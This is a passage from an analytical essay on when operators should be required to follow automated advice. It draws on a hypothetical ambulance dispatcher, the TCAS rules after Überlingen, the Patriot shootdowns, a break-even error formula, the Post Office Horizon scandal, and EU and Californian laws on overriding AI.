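The second premise is true of the dispatch log but not of everything an employer could record. Suppose a third dispatcher, Helen, shares Ruth's opinion of the software but follows it because she thinks staff should keep to the rules. The employer could watch where all three look, and could suspend the penalty for a week and then the rule to see who still follows the software.

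| With the bridge closed | Daniel trusts the software | Ruth fears a reprimand | Helen respects the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule and penalty in force | Sends the named vehicle | Sends the named vehicle | Sends the named vehicle |
| Before pressing the key | Seldom checks the bridge | Often checks the bridge | Often checks the bridge |
| Penalty suspended, rule kept | Sends the named vehicle | Picks another | Sends the named vehicle |
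| Rule suspended | Sends the named vehicle | Picks another | Picks another |

No two columns are the same, so behaviour can in principle separate at least these three motives. Some evidence suggests it can partly do so in practice, since the British signallers' interventions were linked to their trust. The time they spent watching the screens was not, so an employer should not rely on viewing time alone. Suspending the penalty would work only if Ruth believed her manager would keep his word.

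An employer also needs some idea of people's motives to think of these tests. Nobody would keep the rule but suspend the penalty without first suspecting that some dispatchers were afraid of it. Asking the dispatchers would be quicker. A behaviourist can reply that Ruth's answer is behaviour too, which is true in a broad sense, but a researcher who accepts what operators say as data can no longer claim that research doesn't need their reports.

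An operator's knowledge is easier to recover than her motive. An analyst could find the software's fault without speaking to Ruth, by comparing arrival times with the bridge's opening times, and could measure it better than she can from memory. She might even be wrong about the fault. Her advantage is that she knows which of many possible causes to examine, and she knew it months before enough ambulances had been late for anyone to analyse the delays.

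Operators' reasons also matter for preventing accidents, where the behavioural position seems strongest. The Metrorail controller who failed to order manual driving told investigators that he had feared for his job. In a record of behaviour alone, his failure would look like a lapse that a louder alarm or more training might correct. A louder alarm would not have made him less afraid.

### Models and views of persons

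Engineers can leave something out of a model without denying that it exists. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, review models of pilots that engineers use to check aircraft systems. Field tests are expensive and cannot cover enough situations, so engineers also need to simulate the human or prove results about the human and machine together. Wang and Pinto interpret the human as a system with "inputs and outputs, unobservable hidden states, and faults", which sounds like a description of a component. Their reason for including faults is practical. Safety analysts traditionally counted the operator only as a protection against hazards in the machine, and forgot that people fail too.

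Such models do not have to be behavioural either. Critics call trust, workload and similar ideas "folk" models with little scientific basis, but Wang and Pinto keep them because they have proved useful in engineering. They also contrast models that list an operator's observable actions with cognitive models, which can represent the underlying reasons for errors but are harder to verify. A few researchers have used formal logics of knowledge and belief. One group applied such a logic to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, and reproduced the conclusion that just before the crash the pilots did not believe any of the signals on their displays, a disbelief that a record of their control movements would not contain. Wang and Pinto found very little work of this kind compared with models of tasks and workload. Engineering models can represent operators' knowledge, but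 they often omit it because engineers have found it difficult to include.

People can take an interest in operators' attitudes without respecting the operators. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) examines British, American and Australian military documents and argues that the language of trust helps armed forces to adopt robots and AI, while drawing attention away from the people these will be used against. The article does not say that this reduces soldiers to components. But if a commander wants soldiers to trust a system mainly so that they will use it, the commander is treating their trust as one more thing to adjust. Ruth might reasonably prefer an employer who only orders her to press the key over one who also tries to change how she feels about pressing it.

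The charge that behavioural models reduce operators to components therefore fails against such models in general, but it succeeds against people who act as if a model contained everything that matters about the operator. A manager does this when he tells the ambulance board that his dispatchers have accepted the software because they follow it on every call. Engineers could make the same mistake with a controller like that of Akash and colleagues. In the game, a bad choice of armour loses the player 20 seconds. On a real patrol, whoever set ζ at 0.5 would have decided that a soldier should never see the thermal images, and the soldier would be the one the gunmen shot. She could reasonably object that nobody had asked her how much delay she would accept. A button that let her call up the images would largely meet her objection without requiring a better theory of trust.

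Ruth has no use for such a button, because her employer's rule has already taken the decision from her. After six o'clock she passes the software's choice to a crew, much as Birmingham and Taylor's amplifier would, and Jordan might have asked why the employer needs a person to do it. A behavioural account describes her evening work quite accurately, but there is little to describe because of the rule.

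## When is it right to require operators to follow a machine?

An employer can be right to make highly skilled people follow a machine, even though it looks foolish for Ruth's employer to take her evening decisions away from her while the bridge is closed. Airline pilots, for good reasons, have to follow a collision-avoidance computer within seconds, even when an air traffic controller tells them to do the opposite.

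### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) works without help from the ground. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, uses the replies to work out their distance, direction and height, and calculates the time left before the closest approach. Pilots first hear a warning, "traffic, traffic". If the danger continues, they receive a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction such as "climb, climb". *dump1030* (2023), a paper on decoding the system's signals, says the RA comes about 25 seconds before the closest approach. RAs concern only height, because TCAS data on horizontal position are very noisy, as *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* (2011) explains.

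When both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers can exchange the direction of the manoeuvre over a data link (reviewed in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). One crew then hears "climb" and the other "descend".

The designers assumed that a pilot would take five seconds to react and then accelerate at a quarter of the force of gravity. A normal climb or descent advisory requires 1,500 feet a minute. On these assumptions, an aircraft that starts level moves about 460 feet in 25 seconds. Suppose two aircraft start at the same height:

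| First crew (advisory: climb) | Second crew (advisory: descend) | Vertical distance after 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs | Descends | 920 feet |
| Stays level | Descends | 460 feet |
| Descends | Descends | 0 feet |

A pilot who does the opposite of her advisory cancels out the other crew's manoeuvre. Even with an excellent view and sound judgement, she can choose safely only if she knows what the other crew will do. Their computer has calculated their manoeuvre on the assumption that she will follow her own advisory.

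### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. They had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
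|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic. | TCAS warns of traffic. |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich orders a quick descent to 35,000 feet. | |
| 36 | TCAS advises a climb just as the pilot begins to descend. | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot follows it. |
| 33 | The copilot says, "It says climb". The captain replies, "He is guiding us down". | |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order. | |
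| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent. |
| 13 | | The crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear. |
| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb, and the copilot speaks up again. | |

Nothing in this exchange shows that the Tupolev's crew distrusted TCAS. They had conflicting instructions, and the rules of the time, which the BFU found incomplete and partly contradictory, did not clearly settle which came first. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account on an aviation company's blog, the TCAS pilot's guide described the system as a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to mean that the controller had priority. The copilot who spoke up had no official duties on that flight, which may have made him easier to overrule.

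The controller was in a poor position to give either crew instructions. He was working at two screens while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. Maintenance work had cut off his direct telephone lines and his visual collision alert. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to ring him. He told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was ahead to their right, when it was coming from their left.

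A rule that gave controllers priority over TCAS would not have prevented the collision. The controller had given the Boeing's crew no conflicting order, so they would still have followed their TCAS advisory and descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev, since the two collided at 34,890 feet. Having one crew follow TCAS was more dangerous that night than having neither follow it, which is the best argument for making the obligation strict.

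The BFU recommended giving TCAS priority, as did Japan after two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided in 2001. MiGFlug reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, amended its regulations in November 2003 so that an advisory takes precedence over a controller's instruction. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operators, explains that pilots must follow an advisory unless the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. *AIRHILT* (2025) notes that TCAS is also designed to withhold advisories at low altitude.

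### How often pilots follow advisories

Although the duty is strict, pilots often fail to meet it. The most recent published compliance rates appear to come from a radar study for EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) covers 1,176 advisories from a year of flights over the busiest part of Europe. One of its two methods checked whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, and the other allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the aircraft's acceleration.

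| Share of advisories | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, first method | 37.9% | 55.1% |
| Followed, second method | 55.0% | 53.7% |
| Followed at least weakly, second method | 86.4% | 82.1% |

A weak response is in the right direction but too slow or too gentle, so by the second method more than four in five pilots did roughly what the advisory required. In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers warned that 34 per cent had manoeuvred in the opposite direction. That figure comes from the first method, which Michalski and Drozdowski think may count too many responses as opposite. An aircraft that is climbing fast when its pilot has to level off may still be climbing eight seconds later, although the pilot is already slowing the climb. For the Airbus A320 family, 86 of 272 responses were classed as opposite under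 the first method and one under the second.

Pilots still performed poorly on the most demanding manoeuvres. For climb and descend advisories, full compliance never exceeded 33 per cent by either method. Pilots also responded incorrectly to more than half of the advisories that strengthened or reversed an earlier one, which TCAS issues when the first manoeuvre is not working.

Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the pilots' reasons. One common explanation is that pilots ignore advisories when they can see the other aircraft, but the radar data show poor compliance at high altitude too, where this should happen less. Another is that many advisories seem unnecessary. About 65 per cent were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height and another is flying at the next level. If the pilot is about to level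 off anyway, the advisory may look like a false alarm. *Game theoretic modeling of pilot behavior during mid-air encounters* attributes bad responses partly to the combination of frequent false alarms and pilots' own preferences, and partly to designers' unrealistic assumptions about how pilots react.

Lack of practice may also contribute. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary of EUROCONTROL's questionnaire for pilots, reports that training covers the rarer crossing manoeuvres only about 30 per cent of the time. About 5 per cent of pilots who had been involved in an unfollowed advisory reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

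Stricter wording in the regulations would do little to help a pilot who is willing to comply but reacts too gently. Fewer unnecessary advisories would help, and the airline association IATA recommends that pilots slow their climb or descent when they come within 1,000 feet of their assigned height. Manufacturers have also automated the response. Airbus offers a function that helps crews follow an advisory through the autopilot and flight director, the display that guides a pilot's steering. According to 50SkyShades, an aviation news site, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly the manoeuvre automatically, partly because it feared pilots would respond slowly or wrongly.

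Automation moves the obligation from a rule into the equipment, which can create new problems. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of experimental runs. Automatic flying raised full compliance overall but greatly reduced it for crossing climbs, where one aircraft climbs through the other's altitude. A training programme also improved compliance, but changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.

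### The Patriot shootdowns

The case against requiring operators to follow a machine is clearest when they have time to notice an error and nobody else depends on their compliance. Both conditions seem to have held during the 2003 invasion of Iraq when American Patriot air-defence crews shot down a British Tornado, killing two airmen, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

The Patriot can identify and engage targets in a semi-autonomous or autonomous mode. *Developing AI Trust* (2024), an article for people who test military systems, draws on analyses by John Hawley, who studied the Patriot for the US Army. The Army knew the autonomous mode had problems against aircraft but judged it suitable for use against missiles under human oversight. Before the 2003 war, testers had tested the system with a few live interceptions of aircraft, tens of passes by real aircraft and hundreds of simulated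 flights. During the war, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had not included.

In both shootdowns, according to the article, the crews had the time and means to examine the track on their screens and conclude that it was not a missile. They could have stopped the launch or destroyed the interceptor before it reached the aircraft. They did neither because they had learned in training to trust the system rather than question its unusual reports.

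The article attributes the shootdowns to excessive trust, but "trained to trust" is ambiguous. Training may have convinced crews that the Patriot was nearly always right. It may also have taught them that a good crew does not question it, whatever they privately think. A crew member who believed the display and one who doubted it but followed the drill would both have let the missile launch. The article's account of the Army's training does not establish whether either crew trusted the system.

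If the crews trusted the system too much, the Army needed to tell them how often it misclassified aircraft as missiles. If they had doubts but thought that doctrine required them to accept its classifications, they needed permission to act on those doubts and practice doing so. The Army had left them formal power to intervene, so on paper they had more discretion than Ruth has after six o'clock, but training appears to have removed much of it in practice.

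The Army's own confidence in the Patriot also had some basis, since the system intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged in 2003. Those interceptions were evidence that it could hit missiles, but not that it could tell a missile from a Tornado jet. Officers who had seen it hit missiles could easily teach crews to expect it to identify targets correctly too.

### A break-even rule

TCAS and the Patriot suggest that compulsion is justified when operators would make things worse by using their own judgement. A simple calculation shows when this happens. It needs three quantities:

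- p is the share of the machine's advice that is right.
- h is the share of wrong advice that the operator catches.
- f is the share of right advice that the operator wrongly rejects.

Assume that an operator who catches wrong advice then does the right thing, and that one who rejects right advice does the wrong thing. Under strict compliance, the operator makes an error whenever the machine does:

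errors under compliance = 1 − p

An operator with discretion makes two kinds of error. She follows the wrong advice that she fails to catch, and she rejects some advice that was right:

errors under discretion = (1 − p)(1 − h) + pf

Discretion produces fewer errors if the second total is smaller than the first. Subtracting the wrong advice that she would follow in either case leaves

(1 − p)h > pf

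The left side is the share of all decisions that the operator rescues, and the right side is the share that she spoils. She should have discretion if she rescues more than she spoils.

With the bridge open, the software is right 95 per cent of the time, so it is wrong on 50 of every 1,000 calls Ruth handles. If she catches 60 per cent of those mistakes, she corrects 30 and misses 20. If she also rejects 10 per cent of the software's 950 good choices, she adds 95 errors, for a total of 115, or 11.5 per cent. Strict compliance would have produced 5 per cent. If she rejects only 2 per cent of the good choices, she adds 19 errors and her error rate falls to 3.9 per cent, lower than under strict compliance.

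The dispatcher catches the same share of mistakes in both cases, so her value depends on how often she interferes when nothing is wrong. She breaks even when this rate, f, is about 3.2 per cent. If the software were right 99 per cent of the time, she would break even at about 0.6 per cent. An operator therefore needs to be much more careful about overruling a good machine than a mediocre one, even if she spots both machines' mistakes equally well.

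With the bridge closed, when the software is right on only 60 per cent of calls, the answer changes.

| Error rate when the dispatcher catches 60% of mistakes | Bridge open (p = 0.95) | Bridge closed (p = 0.60) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict compliance | 5% | 40% |
| Discretion, rejecting 10% of right advice | 11.5% | 22% |
| Discretion, rejecting 2% of right advice | 3.9% | 17.2% |

When the bridge is closed, even a dispatcher who interferes too much should be free to choose whether to follow the software. Ruth's employer does roughly the opposite, letting dispatchers get permission to depart from the software during the day but not on busy evenings. An employer who calculated a single error rate for the whole day could miss the problem, because the calls for which the rule does most harm are few compared with those taken while the bridge is open.

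The employer also needs to know h and f, but nobody can observe them under strict compliance, because the dispatch log contains no rejected advice, good or bad. One solution is to ask dispatchers to record which vehicle they would send before they see the software's choice, then compare both choices with the vehicle that turned out to be quickest. Otherwise an employer may justify the rule by claiming that dispatchers' judgement is poor without ever having measured it.

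### When one error is worse than the other

The two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Let W be the cost of following wrong advice and R the cost of rejecting right advice. Discretion then has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p)hW > pfR

With the bridge open, the dispatcher who rejects 10 per cent of good choices rescues 30 calls in 1,000 and spoils 95. She should still have discretion if following a bad choice is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, which could be true if the software's mistakes delayed ambulances by half an hour and hers by two minutes. The dispatcher who rejects 2 per cent rescues 30 and spoils 19, so compliance would be better than her judgement only if rejecting a good choice were more than about 1.6 times as harmful as following a bad one.

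The Patriot is a hard case because rejecting its advice when it is right can also kill. In 1991 a Patriot failed to engage a missile, which hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. No crew member had overruled the system, but a crew that wrongly did so could let a missile through with similar results.

Suppose that each missed missile killed 28 people and each downing of a friendly aircraft killed 1.5, the average in 2003. *Developing AI Trust* describes eleven engagements in the 2003 war, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft. At that ratio, if crews could catch 60 per cent of the system's mistakes, giving them discretion would save lives on balance only if they wrongly rejected fewer than about 1 in 140 real missiles. The figure of 28 deaths is extreme, since many missiles would hit nobody, and eleven engagements are too few to estimate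 reliably how often the system is wrong. But a general instruction to question the system more could easily have led to more deaths.

The crews needed freedom to examine tracks that looked unusual, but not to doubt every missile. The system was presumably less reliable on those tracks, and the crews had time to check them. As with Ruth's bridge, the employer should look for the conditions under which p falls and give operators discretion under those conditions.

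### What the calculation leaves out

**Coordination.** The break-even rule treats each decision separately, but in an encounter between two TCAS aircraft, the outcome depends on both crews. If each independently rejects right advice 10 per cent of the time, at least one will do so in 19 per cent of encounters. Each crew also needs to predict what the other will do, so a pilot who is right to doubt an advisory may still be wrong to depart from it. This argument applies only when both aircraft receive an advisory, which happened in 172 of the 1,084 encounters in Michalski and Drozdowski's data. In the others, the main argument for requiring compliance is lack of time.

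Time pressure can make an operator less likely to catch errors. She may catch 60 per cent of them if she has ten minutes but very few if she has five seconds. Taking time to think can also do harm, even when she reaches the right answer. At 1,500 feet a minute, a pilot loses 25 feet of separation for each second spent deciding. The values of h and f should therefore come from tests at the speed of the real job, because tests in a quiet classroom would overstate how well the operator performs.

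**Loss of skill.** Requiring operators to follow a machine can change the quantities used to justify the requirement. If Ruth's colleagues stop choosing vehicles, they will gradually forget which streets flood and which crews are fast, so h will fall and f will rise. Five years later their employer could test them, find that they perform worse than the software, and conclude that the rule had been right from the start. The experienced hotline workers in Allegheny County had learned their job before they were given a scoring tool. An employer who wants staff to have similar skill has to keep giving them practice without the machine.

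A machine may become less accurate than it was in testing. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) points out that automation built on fixed rules works well in predictable settings but often performs poorly in new ones. Even TCAS depends on assumptions about aircraft performance and crowded airspace that were appropriate in the 1990s, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* notes that both have changed since. A rule that requires operators to follow a machine should therefore set a date for checking whether the machine still performs well enough, and someone has to collect reports of bad advice until then.

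An operator may refuse advice on moral grounds even when it is right by the machine's own standard. A Polish job counsellor could accept that the software had placed a homeless man in the correct profile and still think it wrong to deny him training. The calculation would count her refusal as a mistake in f. It also adds up errors without regard to who suffers them. Strict compliance may produce fewer late ambulances in total, but if the software's mistakes always affect patients on the far side of the river, those patients can object that the employer has made service faster for everyone else by making them wait longer. A pilot who refuses a TCAS advisory on principle has a much weaker case, because her refusal endangers the people in the other aircraft, who have no say in it.

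## Who answers for the outcome when an operator complied against his or her own judgement?

Even a justified rule will sometimes make operators follow wrong advice. Suppose Ruth sends the ambulance the software names while the bridge is up, and the patient dies while the crew waits at the barrier. The family's lawyer will ask why she sent that vehicle when she knew about the bridge. If she had broken the rule and sent the nearer one, the patient might have lived, but nobody could have proved that her decision made the difference, and her employer could still have reprimanded her.

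According to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*, health workers told the California assemblymember Liz Ortega that their bosses expected them to follow the output of AI systems. She called this a "double bind", because they risked blame if they followed a wrong output and retaliation if they overrode it. Healthcare Brew reports that in a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of National Nurses United, an American union, 48 per cent said automated reports often did not match their own assessments, and 29 per cent said they could not override the AI with their clinical judgement. The union campaigns for limits on AI, so its members' answers may not be typical of all nurses.

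Complying is usually the safer choice for the operator, as it was for the Polish job counsellors. Ruth's employer can see at once if she breaks the rule, whereas she will face blame for complying only if somebody comes to harm and somebody else investigates.

Since Aristotle, philosophers have mostly held that people are to blame for an outcome only if they had some control over it and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. Ruth knew about the bridge but had very little control after six o'clock, and Daniel, who had no more control than she did, didn't know about it. If an inquest blamed Ruth more than Daniel because of what she knew, other dispatchers would have a reason not to learn about the software's faults. Her managers controlled the rule, and they would also have known about the problem if she had reported it. Her main duty is therefore to report it. Once she has, the managers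 who keep the rule bear most of the responsibility for later delays.

An operator who complies against her own judgement still bears some responsibility for the outcome. If a dispatcher is sure that a child will die unless she sends the nearer ambulance, fear of a reprimand is a poor excuse for complying. How much she has to answer for depends on what else she could have done and what the consequences would have been for her.

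### The moral crumple zone

Accident investigators do not always ask what the operator could have done. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the news coverage that followed. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how responsibility for an action may fall on a person who had limited control over the system's behaviour. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, explains that a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by shifting blame to the nearest operator.

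One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A relief valve stuck open, so cooling water escaped from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the control system sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency pumps, as they had been trained to do. Part of the reactor core melted.

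A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor fault into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room, and found that warnings from a similar incident at an Ohio plant in 1977 had never reached them. Almost anyone with the same training and the same light might have acted as they did, but people who remember only the first conclusion will think that better operators would have prevented the accident.

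The operators at Three Mile Island believed what the panel showed them. An operator who distrusts a system is even easier to blame, because a lawyer can use her doubts as evidence that she knew better than to comply. If Ruth has complained about the bridge for months, her complaints ought to count against her managers, but at an inquest they could also count against her.

The crumple zone idea has limits, because some operators do have control and use it badly. The Metrorail controller who feared for his job had a choice, since he could still have ordered manual driving. Calling him a crumple zone is fair only in the sense that his managers deserved most of the blame.

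### The Post Office and Horizon

Unlike the accident at Three Mile Island, the losses in the British Post Office scandal often had not happened. A computer system reported them, and the Post Office made the people who had to use the system pay for them.

Self-employed subpostmasters run most Post Office branches. From 1999 the Post Office required them to do their accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. Their standard contract made them responsible for losses caused by their own "negligence, carelessness or error", and for any losses caused by their assistants. In practice, the Post Office treated almost any shortfall on Horizon as the subpostmaster's debt.

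At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster compared the cash in the branch with Horizon's figure. From 2005, if Horizon showed more cash than she had, she could pay in the difference or agree to settle it with the Post Office later. The screen offered no way to dispute the difference. She could ring a helpline, but she had to complete the accounts before she could start trading in the next period. If she declared cash that was not there, she committed the crime of false accounting.

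Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of roughly £2,000. She followed the instructions, and the shortfall doubled. She accepted the figures and later pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft. Alan Bates, in Llandudno, refused to pay a shortfall he could not explain. The Post Office wrote off the money but ended his contract in 2003 without giving a reason, and he lost his business.

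Many subpostmasters who reported faults recall the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors and could change branch accounts remotely, although the Post Office denied for years that this was possible. Courts at the time presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, and subpostmasters had no access to the engineers' records. In 2007 the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire who had repeatedly asked for help, to repay about £25,000, and legal costs of £321,000 then bankrupted him. The judge held that Castleton had to prove that the accounts he had signed were wrong.

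Courts across the United Kingdom convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office brought most of the prosecutions. Bates and 554 others sued. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser held that the contract required the Post Office to investigate a shortfall fairly before it demanded the money. In a second judgment that year, he found that software errors had caused shortfalls in branch accounts and that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Hamilton's, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the rest.

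A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction" that its data were always accurate. At least 13 people may have killed themselves because of what happened to them, and about 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. Williams covered this harm and compensation in the first volume, and left the detailed question of who was to blame for a later one.

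The subpostmasters did what Ruth ought to do. They reported the faults to the organisation that could correct them, which then had the control and the knowledge that make someone responsible. The Post Office still read the contract as putting the loss on the subpostmasters. An organisation that can charge operators for a machine's errors has little reason to look for those errors. Reporting a fault therefore protects an operator only if she can later prove she did so, and if her judge is independent of the people who received the report.

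### Can human oversight make matters worse?

Many governments respond to the faults of automated systems by requiring a person to oversee them. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), the public policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies legitimise faulty algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who is nominally in charge.

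For the first claim, Green cites research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He also cites experiments he ran with the computer scientist Yiling Chen, in which people recruited online used a risk score to predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Their predictions were less accurate than the score alone, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. Overrides can also be unfair. One study found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to overrule a lenient recommendation when the defendant was Black.

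Eric Loomis's case illustrates the second claim. He challenged his prison sentence because the judge had considered a risk score whose maker kept the formula secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use such scores, partly because judges could disagree with them. Its reasoning did not depend on evidence that judges could recognise a bad score.

One can reply that some overseers do catch errors. Hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and by the break-even rule, even an imperfect overseer reduces errors if the machine is inaccurate enough. People affected by a decision can also argue with an overseer. Removing the overseer would leave the algorithm in place, so a patient with a wrong score could be worse off.

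Green does not want to abolish human oversight, though this is a good reply to anyone who does. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to approve it. The Allegheny findings are the kind of evidence he asks for, but the workers in that case could still open the original records. The findings therefore do not support a general assumption that people will catch a machine's mistakes.

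Much of Green's evidence concerns people who fail to notice errors, whereas Ruth notices them but cannot act. If a law named her as the software's overseer without changing her employer's rule, patients would be no safer, and she would be easier to blame.

### What the EU AI Act gives operators

The European Union's AI Act is meant to give overseers some real power. Its duties on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI for dispatching emergency services. The Act might not cover Ruth's software if it only applies fixed rules about road distance, because the Act defines AI as having some capacity to infer.

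Article 14 governs the design of a system, and most of the burden falls on the company that provides it. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

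Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at work.

If Ruth worked in the EU and the Act covered her software, her employer could name the supervisor as the overseer. But the supervisor goes home at six, so the employer would have trouble showing that anyone with authority oversaw the evening calls. The employer would probably have to keep a supervisor on duty or give Ruth the code.

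A designer can add a button that lets an operator override the system, but only an employer or a law can protect her from being punished for pressing it. An employer who disciplined everyone who pressed the button could hardly claim that its overseers had authority, and a regulator could fine it up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large company). But the Act gives a dismissed worker no right to her job back. EU whistleblower law would help Ruth if she reported her employer to a regulator for breaching the Act, but it would not obviously help her if she only sent the nearer ambulance. In that case she would have to rely on national employment law.

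Operators will also have to wait for these provisions. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

### Nurses' right to override

American nurses' unions have asked for both the ability to override AI and protection for those who override it. In September 2026 California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom a bill for each. He signed the override bill and vetoed the protection bill.

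California's AB 1979 takes effect on 1 January 2027. Health facilities must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care (CalMatters, *AB 1979*, 2026). These systems use AI to produce predictions or recommendations about treatment. An earlier version of the bill would have required facilities to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on a system's output. The California Hospital Association objected that hospitals could not "ensure" how clinicians used their judgement. It became neutral after legislators amended the bill (California Hospital Association, *Bill Tracker*, 2026).

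AB 2575, the bill that Newsom vetoed, dealt with both halves of Ortega's double bind. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the April version would have barred employers from retaliating against workers who overrode a system on clinical grounds, and would have protected workers who complied with a system their employer had provided or approved. By May, according to the Board, the ban covered only retaliation based "solely" on overriding or relying on a system.

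The change mattered most to nurses in Ruth's position. The June text of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) protected workers "using their professional judgment" when they overrode or relied on a system. A nurse who followed an output she believed was wrong had arguably set her judgement aside, so an employer could have claimed the protection did not cover her. The April wording would clearly have covered her.

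In lawsuits by injured patients, the bill would also have barred a company that developed or deployed a system from arguing that a nurse's failure to override it was a "superseding cause", meaning a later event that ends the company's liability. National Nurses United's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* presents this as a way to stop companies from scapegoating health workers. But the June text still let a company offer evidence that other people were partly at fault. A jury could have divided the blame between the hospital and the nurse, although the hospital could not have avoided liability by blaming only the nurse.

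A federal bill goes further in some respects. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *Right to Override Act* (2025) on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its health committee. The bill would require employers to let professionals override an output when they judge this appropriate for the patient. Employers could not dismiss them, worsen their schedules or give them poor performance reviews for overriding, and workers could sue. The bill also covers people who decide on insurance coverage, so it would presumably protect a naviHealth doctor who departed from nH Predict. But its ban on punishment covers only those who override, so it would not protect a nurse whose employer blamed her for following a bad output.

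| | Power to override | Protection for overriding | Protection for following a wrong output | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes, for those assigned to oversee high-risk systems | None stated | None stated | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California AB 1979 | Employer must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' judgement | None stated | None stated | Applies from January 2027 |
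| California AB 2575 | Yes, within professional judgement | Yes, if the override is the sole reason for the penalty | Uncertain if the worker disagreed with the output | Vetoed in September 2026 |
| Right to Override Act | Yes | Yes | None stated | Introduced in October 2025 |

### Employers' objections

Hospitals argued that AB 2575 would protect bad decisions as well as good ones. A coalition of hospitals, physicians and insurers wrote in the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) that the bill would give workers "unrestrained authority" to override a system without review. The coalition feared that an employer could be liable for disciplining a clinician whose override had harmed a patient, or even for reviewing the case. Ortega replied that nurses would still have to meet the standard of care, and the June text contained a clause to that effect.

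The hospitals overstated what the bill allowed, but they identified a real difficulty. Suppose a nurse overrides a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient dies. The hospital disciplines her for poor judgement, and she complains that it punished her solely for overriding the software. Under the bill, California's Labor Commissioner, who normally handles disputes about matters such as unpaid wages, would have had to decide whether her judgement met the clinical standard.

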